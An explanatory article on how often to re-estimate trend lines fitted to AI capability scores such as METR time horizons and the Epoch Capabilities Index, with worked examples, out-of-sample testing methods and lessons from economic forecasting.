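# How often and when to re-estimate trend models of AI capability progress

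## Trend models of AI progress and what it means to refit them

A trend model of AI progress is a line or curve that a forecaster fits to the capability scores of AI systems, plotted against their release dates, and extends to forecast later scores. Investors, safety researchers and governments use these forecasts, usually to judge when AI systems will reach a level of ability that matters to them. AI companies keep releasing new systems, and with each new score the forecaster can leave the line alone, refit it, or decide that progress has changed in kind and that a line of the old form no longer fits. Refitting, or re-estimation, means computing the model's coefficients again on the updated data while keeping the model's form.

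Two series of scores come up often in this work: the time horizon, which the non-profit METR measures, and the Epoch Capabilities Index. They use related statistics, but one unit of progress means something different in each.

### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) rates an AI model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured as the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine-learning research. One of the easiest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. A hard one, speeding up a Python program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. The team timed professionals on most of the tasks, with over 800 attempts, and used the geometric mean of the successful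 times as the length of each task. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and recorded success or failure.

For each AI model they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that links the length of a task to the probability of success:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, which METR wants to estimate. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the fitted probability of success is exactly 50%. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes.

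The two hours in a two-hour time horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the AI's chance of success on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

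METR's method does not use release dates to estimate time horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress that the exponential growth in METR's well-known plot is therefore an empirical finding, not an assumption of the method. They also found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a model moves from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend line treats these two steps as equal because both are a factor of ten. A forecaster who refits just after the best models have passed the 2-to-30-minute range may therefore mistake this unevenness in the scale for a change in the pace of progress.

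METR also warned in May 2026 that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out that November with far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

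### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, wear out quickly: within a year or two the best models score close to full marks and the test no longer separates them. The research organisation Epoch AI gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It resembles item response theory, a technique from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. For a model m and a benchmark b,

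expected score = σ(α · (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α a slope that belongs to the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The worked example in Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows what the slope does. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

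Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from the benchmark scores alone, without using release dates. A benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it, so the method needs models with scores on several of the same benchmarks. Because Epoch AI fits everything together, a new result for one model can slightly change the capability estimates of others.

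The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

### From scores to a trend line

Forecasters usually fit trends only to frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier release when they came out, so most releases are excluded. Epoch AI's ECI data covered well over a hundred models as of 1 September 2026, and 23 of them belong to the two frontier trends that Epoch AI fitted.

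For the time horizon, the basic trend model is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log2(horizon) = a + b·t

Now t is the release date. One step up on a base-2 logarithmic scale is one doubling, so b is the number of doublings per year and 1/b is the doubling time in years. Ordinary least squares picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days this way, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Their estimate corresponds to a b of about 1.8 doublings per year.

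The straight line, which represents exponential growth in the horizon, is a modelling choice. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic growth, and both fitted its original data much worse. It decided against an S-curve because, when growth has not yet begun to slow, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

The trend model for the ECI is ECI = a + b·t, with b in points per year. It needs no logarithm because the ECI scale already behaves like one. Epoch AI estimates b at 14 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and 6 for earlier models.

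### Five responses to a new result

An invented series makes the options concrete. Suppose that six frontier models come out over 31 months, with these time horizons:

| Model | Release (month) | Time horizon | log2(minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 min | 2 |
| B | 9 | 8 min | 3 |
| C | 13 | 16 min | 4 |
| D | 18 | 32 min | 5 |
| E | 25 | 64 min | 6 |
| F | 31 | 256 min | 8 |

Before F appears, the least-squares line through A to E is log2(horizon) = 1.83 + t/6, with t in months, so the doubling time is six months. For month 31, when F appears, the line predicts 128 minutes. F's horizon is 256 minutes, one doubling above the forecast. The forecaster now needs a new forecast for month 43, a year after F.

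The forecaster can **do nothing** and keep the coefficients estimated from A to E. This is a fixed-coefficient forecast. The old line gives 512 minutes, or 8.5 hours, and the forecaster treats F's distance above the line as a chance deviation that will not last.

To **re-anchor**, the forecaster keeps the old slope but starts from F's level. Two more doublings in twelve months turn 256 minutes into 1,024, about 17 hours. This treats F's lead as permanent, but not as evidence about the speed of progress.

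To **refit on an expanding window**, the forecaster fits a new line to all the data so far, A to F. The doubling time falls to 5.2 months. The new line passes through about 184 minutes at month 31 rather than through F, because it is also fitted to the five older models. Its forecast for month 43 is 15 hours, a little less than with re-anchoring.

A **rolling-window refit** uses only the most recent models, here the latest four, C to F. It gives a doubling time of 4.7 months and a forecast of about 21 hours. Adding F to the window removes B, so the slope can change because of the model dropped as well as the one added. The previous window, B to E, gave a doubling time of 5.4 months, while the full set of five models gave 6.

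The forecaster **re-specifies** the trend after concluding that one straight line is the wrong form. The new form allows a bend at month 25, when E came out. F is the only AI model released after the bend, so it alone determines the new slope. That slope is two doublings in six months, or one every three months, which gives a forecast of 68 hours.

| Response to model F | Doubling time | Forecast for month 43 | Forecast for month 55 |
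|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6.0 months | 8.5 hours | 34 hours |
| Re-anchor | 6.0 months | 17 hours | 68 hours |
| Refit, expanding window | 5.2 months | 15 hours | 73 hours |
| Refit, rolling window | 4.7 months | 21 hours | 121 hours |
| Re-specify with a bend | 3.0 months | 68 hours | 1,092 hours |

The highest forecast is 8 times the lowest after one year and 32 times the lowest after two. At month 43, refitting on all six models gives a lower forecast than re-anchoring, but by month 55 it gives a higher one, because the refitted line starts lower and climbs faster.

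Re-specification can change the trend in many ways. If the forecaster had added a one-off jump at F instead of a bend, with the old slope resuming afterwards, the forecast would have been 17 hours, the same as with re-anchoring but for a different reason. In real data, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an ECI trend with a bend in April 2024, after which the slope is 90% steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight forms on each of four series, including a single line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

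These responses can be combined. A forecaster might refit once a year and re-anchor in between, or refit only when a score falls far from the trend line. How often to refit is therefore a separate decision from which data to refit on.

### Why the choice matters

Small differences in slope grow into large differences in forecasts. If two fitted lines start from the same point but differ by d doublings a year, their forecasts differ by a factor of 2^(d·T) after T years. For example, Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year on the original, unscaled version of the ECI, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, which looks fairly narrow. When they extended the trend three years, to October 2028, and converted the result into a time horizon, the central forecast was 17 weeks and the interval ran from 2.6 to 30 weeks, more than a factor of ten.

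The choice of fitting window can matter more than the sampling error. When METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, it reported doubling times of about 196 days for the series since 2019 (with older estimates standing in for the earliest models), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over two years, these rates multiply the time horizon by about 13, 48 and 300. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on that suite. Two years of growth from there at these rates would give horizons of 70 hours, 255 hours or about 1,600 hours, roughly equal to two working weeks, six working weeks or most of a working year.

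Larger data sets would reduce the problem, but these are small. METR's larger suite had only 11 frontier models at its release, and the ECI trend for reasoning models is fitted to 13. Kwa and colleagues said they had low confidence in their own 2024–2025 trend because it contained only seven. The newest point has high leverage in such a short series because it is at the end of the line. In the invented example, F alone cut the doubling time from 6.0 to 5.2 months. If there had been ten models at each of the five earlier dates, scattered around the same line, the same surprise would have cut it only to 5.8 months.

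The newest point is also often a poor measurement. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of more than two doublings, which is wide enough to contain a surprise as large as F's. The interval somewhat overstates the risk to the fitted trend, because all the models attempt the same tasks, and an unusually easy or hard set moves all their horizons in the same direction. That is why Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of their trend more than the horizon of any one model.

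Frontier models also arrive at irregular intervals. On the ECI, GPT-4 kept its lead for almost a year after March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by a third of a point. In 2025, o3 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than two points after only 16 days. A rolling window of four models may therefore cover four months or two years, while a one-year window may hold two models or seven. METR's series is delayed further because an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks and METR skips some releases. Claude Fable 5 set the ECI record on 9 June 2026, and no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten it by 1 September, although Claude Opus 5 came within a point. A forecaster who refits only when the record is broken ignores those twelve weeks, even though a stretch without records is some evidence about the slope.

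A line's fit to the existing points cannot settle which response is best. The bent line in the example was bound to pass exactly through F, so its fit there is no evidence that it will predict month 43 well. Policies should be compared by their out-of-sample error, the gap between a forecast and an outcome that the forecaster did not use to fit the model. They should also be compared at different forecast horizons, meaning how far ahead the forecast looks (not METR's time horizon), because a policy that does well three months ahead may do badly at two years.

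Refitting can make a forecast sensitive to a correction in a single score. Suppose METR rechecked model F and corrected its score to 128 minutes. The fixed line would not move, but the expanding-window doubling time would go from 5.2 months back to 6.0, and the doubling time after the bend would go from 3.0 months back to 6.0. The change after the bend would lower the forecast for month 43 from 68 hours to 8.5. Anyone who had planned around the higher figure would have to start again, so the evidence also has to show how much accuracy a forecaster gains by accepting revisions of that size.

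## How fixed and refitted models are compared out of sample

Forecasters use past data to test policies for responding to new results, because waiting to see which policy works best would take years. They pick an earlier date, hide all later data, make the forecast each policy would have given, and compare it with what happened.

### The rolling-origin test

The usual design is a rolling-origin test:

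1. Choose a forecast origin, a date with enough earlier scores to fit the model.
2. Fit the model on those earlier scores only.
3. Forecast a later score, such as that of the next frontier model or the best score a year ahead.
4. Compare the forecast with the outcome and record the error.
5. Move the origin forward and repeat until the data run out.

With a single forecast origin, the result may depend on one unusual release that came next. Moving the origin gives several forecast errors from different periods.

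Fixed and refitted models differ only in step 2. *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability* (West and McCracken, 1995) distinguishes three schemes. In the fixed scheme, the tester fits the model only at the first origin. In the other two, the tester refits it at every origin, using either an expanding or a rolling window.

The invented series of models A to F from the previous section can serve as a small test. The first origin is month 13, when model C came out. From each origin, the tester forecasts the next frontier model. All figures are log2 of the time horizon in minutes, so one unit is one doubling.

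| Scheme | Forecast for D (actual 5) | Forecast for E (actual 6) | Forecast for F (actual 8) | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from A to C | 4.56 | 5.59 | 6.47 | 0.95 |
| Re-anchored, slope from A to C | 4.73 | 6.03 | 6.88 | 0.67 |
| Expanding window | 4.56 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 0.63 |
| Rolling window, latest three | 4.56 | 6.58 | 7.04 | 0.70 |

The fixed, expanding and rolling schemes give the same forecast for D because they all use the same three models, A, B and C. Their later forecasts differ. The rolling scheme's forecast for E is too high because its window has dropped A and contains only B, C and D, which came in quick succession.

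In West and McCracken's fixed scheme, the coefficients stay frozen, but the forecasts still use data that arrive later. Many economic models predict the next value from the latest ones, so they start from the current level even with old coefficients, whereas a trend line's only input is the date. "Fixed coefficients" in an economics paper may therefore be closer to re-anchoring an AI trend line than to leaving it alone. In the example, re-anchoring lowers the RMSE from 0.95 to 0.67.

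The tester also chooses the size of the first fit, the forecast horizon, and how far to move the origin each time. Tashman noted that researchers had not formally analysed such choices, which made accuracy studies hard to replicate and compare. Using more data for the first fit gives better coefficient estimates but leaves fewer forecasts to judge them by (Clark and McCracken, 2011, *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*). According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most practitioners prefer an expanding window for short series because it uses the whole history. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes starting with an expanding window and switching to a rolling one once there is enough data.

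A test of refitting should also keep the form of the model constant. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, points out that routine updates often re-estimate the coefficients and choose a new form at the same time. A test of such updates can't separate the effect of new coefficients from the effect of a new form.

### Scoring the forecasts

The RMSE (root mean squared error) is the square root of the average squared error. The expanding window's errors in the table are 0.44, 0 and 1.00. Their squares are 0.19, 0 and 1, which average 0.40, so the RMSE is 0.63. The plain average of the three errors is 0.48. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives large misses more weight, and F alone accounts for 84% of the total squared error.

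These errors are on a log scale. An error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of two, regardless of the horizon's length, and an RMSE of 0.63 corresponds to a factor of about 1.5. Errors in minutes would be a poor guide because, on any exponentially growing series, an RMSE in raw units mostly measures accuracy on the newest models. For example, the expanding window missed D by 8 minutes and F by 128 minutes, so F would account for 99.6% of the squared error.

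A density forecast also states how uncertain the forecaster is, and the score should take that into account. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, defines the log score as the logarithm of the forecast density at the value that occurred, and a higher score is better. Suppose two forecasters both centre a bell curve for F on 7, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other with a standard deviation of 1. If F comes in at 8, the narrow curve has a density of 0.108 at that value and the wide one 0.242. Their log scores (using natural logarithms) are −2.23 and −1.42, so the wide forecast scores better. If F comes in at 7, the log scores are −0.23 and −0.92, and the narrow forecast scores better. RMSE rates the two forecasters as equal in both cases. Refitting usually changes the spread of a forecast as well as its centre, so it can improve one score and worsen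 the other.

### Testing whether the difference is luck

In the example the expanding window beat the fixed line by 0.63 to 0.95, but three forecasts are very few. The standard check is the test that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. For each forecast, the tester subtracts one policy's squared error from the other's. If the policies are equally accurate on average, these differences should average close to zero. The test statistic is

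DM = mean(d) / standard error of mean(d), where d = e₁² − e₂²

and e₁ and e₂ are the two policies' errors. For the fixed line against the expanding window, the three differences are 0, 0.17 and 1.34. Their mean is 0.50 and its standard error 0.42, so DM is about 1.2. The usual threshold is about 2 in large samples, and 4.3 for an ordinary t-test on three observations. The gap between the policies could easily be chance.

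The simple standard error assumes that the differences are uncorrelated. Forecasts more than one step ahead overlap, so their errors are correlated, and economists instead use a variance estimate that corrects for this. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) showed in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that this estimate is often negative in small samples, which leaves the standard error undefined.

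A test can compare either models or ways of using them. Kenneth West's 1996 test compares the models themselves. It uses the observed errors to assess how accurate each model would be with its true coefficients, as if the forecaster had unlimited data to estimate them. Clark and McCracken extended this approach to nested models, where one model is a special case of the other. For instance, a straight trend line is a bent line whose bend is zero. If the true trend has no bend, both models make identical forecasts at their true coefficients. The difference in their losses is then always zero and has no variance, so the usual thresholds don't apply, and the tester needs special ones from theory or simulation.

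The bent line also has an extra coefficient to estimate, and the noise in that estimate makes its forecasts worse. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* describes how to subtract this noise before comparing the errors. The adjustment is right for testing whether the bend is real, but as Clark and McCracken explain, such tests can favour the larger model even when its actual forecasts were worse.

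Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, proposed comparing whole forecasting methods. A method includes the model, the estimation procedure and the data window, because a good model can forecast badly if its coefficients are imprecise. This comparison is much closer to the decision about refitting than West's approach is. If a trend has a constant slope, lines fitted on a long and a short window would end up with the same coefficients given unlimited data, and West's approach would treat them as the same model. With a dozen data points they give different forecasts, and the forecaster needs to know about that difference. Giacomini and White accept that out-of-sample tests are less suited to identifying the true model, since a test on the full sample uses more of the information.

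Their test is awkward to use here because it works with rolling windows but not expanding ones. It requires estimation error to persist, but in an expanding window that error shrinks as data accumulate. Clark and McCracken later developed a test of actual forecast accuracy that allows expanding windows, but only for nested linear models.

Researchers also dispute whether the hypothesis behind the Giacomini-White test can hold. The hypothesis is that a forecaster can never predict from current information which method will do better next time. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, showed that under squared error this requires the expected outcome to lie exactly halfway between the two forecasts every time. They argue that this can't happen when forecasters estimate their coefficients on a rolling window. McCracken (2020), in *Tests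 of Conditional Predictive Ability*, constructed a case where it does, but agreed that such cases are very unlikely.

This problem can cause many false alarms. In one of Zhu and Timmermann's simulations, with 100 forecasts, a window of three observations and skewed errors, the two methods were equally accurate on average, so any difference a test detected was a false alarm. The nominal false-alarm rate was 5%, but the actual rate was 26% for the Giacomini-White test and 20% for the Diebold-Mariano test with a standard correction. A simpler procedure had a rate of 6%. It divides the series of loss differences into blocks, averages each block, and runs a t-test on the averages. Average accuracy in samples of realistic size is a sensible thing to test for refitting policies, and testing it doesn't require the doubtful hypothesis.

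### When the better policy changes over time

Two methods can have the same average accuracy over a whole period even if each was better for part of it. For example, a fixed line may forecast better while growth is steady, and a rolling window may forecast better after growth speeds up. Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, therefore compare accuracy within a moving window of forecasts. Their fluctuation test plots the average loss difference in each window, scaled by its variability, between two boundary lines. If the path crosses a boundary, the test rejects the hypothesis that the methods were equally accurate throughout. They also provide a test for a single abrupt reversal in relative accuracy, with an estimate of its date.

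Rossi compares two forecasts of the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar. One assumes no change, and the other uses the gap between British and American interest rates. Their mean squared errors are almost the same, 0.0245 and 0.0249, and tests of average accuracy find no significant difference. The fluctuation test shows that the interest-rate forecast was better in the mid-1980s and lost its advantage afterwards. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu report in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that if relative accuracy varies over time, the false-alarm rate of the Diebold-Mariano test falls below its nominal 5% and towards zero in large samples.

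Rossi argues against choosing a policy by testing the trend for a structural break, because a break is neither necessary nor sufficient for relative accuracy to change. For example, the bias that a break adds to one forecast may equal the estimation noise in the other, and the comparison then gives the same result as before.

### Common traps

Overlapping horizons make the evidence look larger than it is. If a tester has three years of outcomes and makes a one-year forecast every month, that gives 25 forecasts, but neighbouring ones share eleven of their twelve months, and a single lasting jump in the frontier affects about twelve of them. The data contain only three non-overlapping one-year forecasts. Longer horizons leave fewer forecasts to test in any field. *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries* (2025) set aside 20 years of mortality data for testing, which allowed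 20 forecasts one year ahead but only one forecast 20 years ahead. The same design gives eleven forecasts ten years ahead, of which no more than two don't overlap.

Data revisions can also distort the comparison. In Rossi's example, the GDP figure for December 2000 that an economist downloads a year later may differ from the one forecasters had at the time. A realistic test uses the data as published at each forecast origin. A test on today's ECI file instead bases a 2024 forecast on scores that partly depend on later models and benchmarks. This probably makes refitting look better than it is, because a refit relies on the newest scores, which have had the least time to be corrected at the forecast origin.

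Hindsight can also influence which curves a tester compares. A tester may hide every score after June 2024 and still include a curve with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which few forecasters would have considered before OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September. Hindsight can affect the choice of rolling window length in the same way. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) warns that repeating tests with different windows can amount to data snooping, and proposes tests that cover a wide range of window lengths. It also helps to settle the design before seeing the results, as Epoch AI did when it chose six months as its main forecast horizon.

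If every release counts once, busy periods dominate the score. With seven frontier models in one year and two in the next, the first year gets 78% of the weight, so the policy that suited that year usually wins. Epoch AI therefore also scores forecasts day by day, interpolating between releases. Scoring by date also avoids using information that a real forecaster would lack. In the example with models A to F, the tester knew when the next frontier model would come out and that it would set a record.

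### What ten to twenty frontier models can show

If the first fit uses five of the 11 frontier models that METR's larger suite started with, six forecasts of the next model remain. A fixed line and an expanding window give the same first forecast, so only five forecasts can help show which policy is better. If the policies were equally good and each comparison were an independent coin toss, one of them would still win all five with a probability of 1 in 16, or about 6%, which misses the usual 5% standard. With 20 frontier models there would be 14 informative comparisons, and one policy would have to win at least 12 to meet that standard. Treating the comparisons as coin tosses overstates the evidence, because a fixed line that starts with a poor slope keeps it, which makes its errors related.

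More elaborate tests don't solve the shortage of data. West and McCracken's theory assumes that the fitting and testing samples are both large relative to the forecast horizon. The smallest samples in Zhu and Timmermann's simulations had 100 forecasts. Their block method can be run on a handful of forecasts, but they used two blocks, and with two the t-statistic must exceed 12.7 to be significant.

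A short series can still reveal a large, persistent error. If each of the last six frontier models lands further above a fixed line than the one before, the line needs replacing, whether the pace of progress changed or the first five models gave a poor estimate of it. The errors also show roughly how far off a forecast of the next model tends to be. The tester can drop one model at a time to see how fragile a ranking is. Epoch AI does this, and describes the check as approximate rather than a formal statistical test. In the invented series, the expanding window has the lowest RMSE when F is included. Without F, re-anchoring wins by 0.19 to 0.31, and the rolling window drops from third place to last.

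So few points can't reliably rank policies whose errors differ by 10% or 20%, and they are very weak evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead. Adding another AI series helps less than it seems to, because the ECI and the time horizon cover many of the same models, and a surprise like F would probably show up in both. Any backtest also has only one history, which a policy can overfit, as *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) warns. To judge modest differences between policies, AI forecasters have to borrow evidence from fields with longer or more numerous series, especially economics.

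## Why newer data can make a forecast worse

Economists have disputed since the 1980s whether forecasters should refit a model whenever new data arrive. More data normally make estimates more precise, but refitting can make forecasts worse if the forecaster drops older data to make room for the new, or if the newest data are a poor guide to the period ahead.

### The dispute over exchange rates

The dispute grew out of Meese and Rogoff (1983), *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, which tested models by forecasting the dollar's value against the German mark, the Japanese yen, the British pound and a weighted average of currencies. The models explained exchange rates by differences between countries in variables such as money supply, income and interest rates. Meese and Rogoff first fitted each model to monthly data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast up to a year ahead.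 They then added one month of data at a time, refitting and forecasting again, until mid-1981. They called this procedure "rolling regressions", although they used an expanding window, meaning that each refit kept all the earlier data.

Almost no version of any model beat a random walk, which forecasts that the exchange rate will stay where it is. The models did no better even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual later values of money supply, income and interest rates, which a real forecaster would have had to guess. The random walk was itself inaccurate, with an RMSE on the dollar–mark rate of about 3% one month ahead and 13% a year ahead. It has no coefficients to refit, but it does use the newest observation because each forecast starts from the latest exchange rate, much like a re-anchored trend line.

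Swamy and Schinasi (1986) argued in *Should Fixed Coefficients be Reestimated Every Period for Extrapolation?* that forecast accuracy is "not necessarily improved" when a forecaster re-estimates a fixed coefficient model after each new observation. They used "fixed coefficient model" to mean one that assumes the same true coefficients in every period, even if the forecaster re-estimates them every month.

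Their reasoning depends on the difference between a stable forecast and an accurate one. If many forecasters fit the same model to different samples from the same process, the variance of the predictor measures how widely their forecasts scatter around their own average. That average may be far from the actual outcome, in which case a low variance only means that the forecasters agree on a wrong figure. According to Swamy and Schinasi, a forecaster who wants the best chance of beating rival forecasts has to minimize the mean squared error around the outcome. The data that achieve this may exclude the most recent observations.

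One case in which refitting fails to help is enough to prove that forecasts are "not necessarily improved" by it, but doesn't show how common such cases are. Only tests on many series could establish the much stronger claim that refitting usually harms forecasts. Some later evidence favours refitting. For instance, the economists Marcin Kolasa and Michał Rubaszek found that refitting a model of the US economy more often gave better density forecasts.

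The journal version of the paper, *Should fixed coefficients be re‐estimated every period for extrapolation?* (Swamy and Schinasi, 1989), added an example in which a model that was not re-estimated as new data came in beat several that were, as well as a random walk. However, the winning model let its coefficients vary randomly over time, while the re-estimated models assumed constant coefficients, so the comparison can't separate the effect of re-estimation from the effect of the model's form.

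Schinasi and Swamy's 1987 paper on exchange rates, *The Out-of-Sample Forecasting Performance of Exchange Rate Models*, has a similar limitation. They retested the kinds of model that Meese and Rogoff had used. With constant coefficients, they confirmed most of the earlier conclusions. When they let the coefficients change, some models beat the random walk for the dollar against the pound, the mark and the yen. But the model that generally did best also had the previous exchange rate as an input, which ties its forecasts to the recent level.

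Noise from refitting probably wasn't the main reason the original models failed. Meese and Rogoff also tried coefficients from economic theory and earlier research, leaving only the intercept to estimate, and these models still didn't beat the random walk at horizons under a year. The exchange-rate results are therefore stronger evidence against assuming a constant relationship than for keeping old coefficients.

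### The trade-off on a straight line

For a trend line, the forecaster can calculate when refitting helps. The expected squared error of a forecast has three parts:

expected squared error = noise in the outcome + variance of the forecast + bias²

Bias is the average gap between forecast and outcome. Suppose that scores arrive at equal intervals and lie on a straight line, apart from independent noise with standard deviation σ. The forecaster fits a line to n scores by least squares and forecasts the score h steps after the last one. If the slope never changes, there is no bias, and the expected squared error is

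σ² · [1 + 1/n + 12(h + (n − 1)/2)² / (n(n² − 1))]

The 1 represents the noise in the future score, and 1/n reflects uncertainty about the height of the line at the middle of the data. The last term reflects uncertainty about the slope and grows with the square of h + (n − 1)/2, the distance from the middle of the data to the forecast date. For forecasts far ahead, this term is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of n, so halving the number of scores can make it about eight times as large.

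Suppose there are twelve scores, the slope rises by δ after the sixth, and the forecaster wants to predict point 16, four steps after the last score.

A line fitted to **all twelve points** has its middle at 6.5, 9.5 steps from point 16. The squared distances of the points from the middle add up to 143, so noise contributes σ²(1 + 1/12 + 9.5²/143), or 1.71σ², to the expected squared error. The line captures only 56% of the rise in slope, and its forecast is 2.9δ too low on average, which adds another 8.4δ².

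A line fitted to the last six points has no bias, because all six come after the change. It uses only half the data, so noise contributes 3.58σ² to the expected squared forecast error.

The forecaster can also **freeze the slope** at its value for the first six points and re-anchor at point 12. The noise in point 12 and in the outcome contributes 2σ². The error in the frozen slope, carried forward four steps, adds 0.91σ². The forecast also misses the rise in slope over all four steps, which adds 16δ².

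The table includes two more methods, and a second case in which the faster pace ends at point 12 and the old slope returns.

| Method | New slope lasts | Old slope returns after point 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Refit on all 12 points | 1.71σ² + 8.4δ² | 1.71σ² + 1.2δ² |
| Refit on the last 6 points | 3.58σ² | 3.58σ² + 16δ² |
| Slope from the first 6, re-anchored | 2.91σ² + 16δ² | 2.91σ² |
| Slope from all 12, re-anchored | 2.42σ² + 3.1δ² | 2.42σ² + 5.1δ² |
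| Line from the first 6, left alone | 10.1σ² + 100δ² | 10.1σ² + 36δ² |

If the new slope lasts and δ is below about 0.2σ, the frozen slope forecasts better than a refit to the last six points. The slope has changed, and the six-point refit is the only method without bias, but its noise adds more error here than the frozen slope's bias does. The six-point refit beats the twelve-point refit only if δ is above about 0.47σ. If δ is between 0.36σ and 0.62σ, the best of the five methods is to estimate the slope from all twelve points and re-anchor the trend line at the last one.

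In this case, refitting on all twelve points always does at least as well as freezing the slope, whatever the size of δ. The harm comes from discarding half the data, so refitting on an expanding window avoids it. Keeping the old line unchanged is by far the worst choice, mainly because it means extrapolating ten steps beyond the last point used to fit it.

Suppose that in an AI series one step is three months, the old doubling time is six months, and σ is half a doubling. A δ of 0.2σ shortens the doubling time to about 5.0 months, and a δ of 0.47σ shortens it to about 4.1. The pace of progress would therefore have to rise by almost half before the forecaster did better with the last six scores than with all twelve. This is a favourable case for the short window, because the window begins exactly where the slope changes. A refit on only the last three points would have an expected squared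 error of 13.8σ², nearly four times that of the six-point refit. In practice the forecaster knows neither δ nor the date of the change, and has to rely on rules for choosing a window.

Estimates that change little between refits do not guarantee accurate forecasts. Ericsson (1991), in *Parameter Constancy, Mean Square Forecast Errors, and Measuring Forecast Performance*, concluded that constant coefficients and a low mean squared error are both necessary for good forecasting, but together are still not sufficient.

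### When the newest scores are a poor guide

If the old slope returns after point 12, the frozen, re-anchored slope has no bias, and it now beats every other method in the table once δ exceeds about 1.0σ. Swamy and Schinasi described this situation, in which the best estimate of the slope leaves out the latest data. The twelve scores are the same in both cases, so the forecaster needs some other reason to think the faster pace will or won't last, such as knowing what caused it.

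A one-off jump can also bias a refit. Suppose the true slope never changes, but the last three of the twelve scores are all one doubling higher because a new technique raised capability once. A least-squares fit turns part of that jump into a steeper slope. Twelve steps ahead, the forecast from a refit on all twelve points is 0.9 doublings too high on average. A refit on only the last six is 3.2 doublings too high on average, an overestimate by a factor of about nine. Keeping the slope from the first six points and starting the forecast from the last score gives no bias.

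The newest score may also be wrong. In the twelve-point refit, the forecast for point 16 shifts by 45% of any error in the last score. If that score has only the usual noise, leaving it out and fitting the other eleven raises the expected squared error of the forecast from 1.71σ² to 2.00σ². Leaving it out therefore helps only if the score has an additional error larger than about 1.2σ. Re-anchoring is more sensitive to such an error because it carries the whole error into every later forecast.

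A model that closely fits an unusual period can forecast badly afterwards. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, fitted two models to monthly UK GDP for 2019 and 2020, which included the Covid lockdowns, and forecast the following eighteen months. The simple model, which predicted each month's GDP from the previous month's, fitted the lockdown period very poorly but forecast well. The second model added seven terms for unusual months and shifts in level, and it fitted the past far better but forecast much worse.

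The three economists attribute the simple model's success to the large shifts in GDP during the lockdowns. These shifts push the estimated link between one month's GDP and the next towards 1, which keeps the forecasts close to the latest level. The second model may have failed because it treated the lockdowns as changes in level and ignored changes in how GDP moved from month to month. The economists also list overfitting and bad luck as possible reasons. In other tests, they found that forecasts could improve markedly when the model allowed for both kinds of change.

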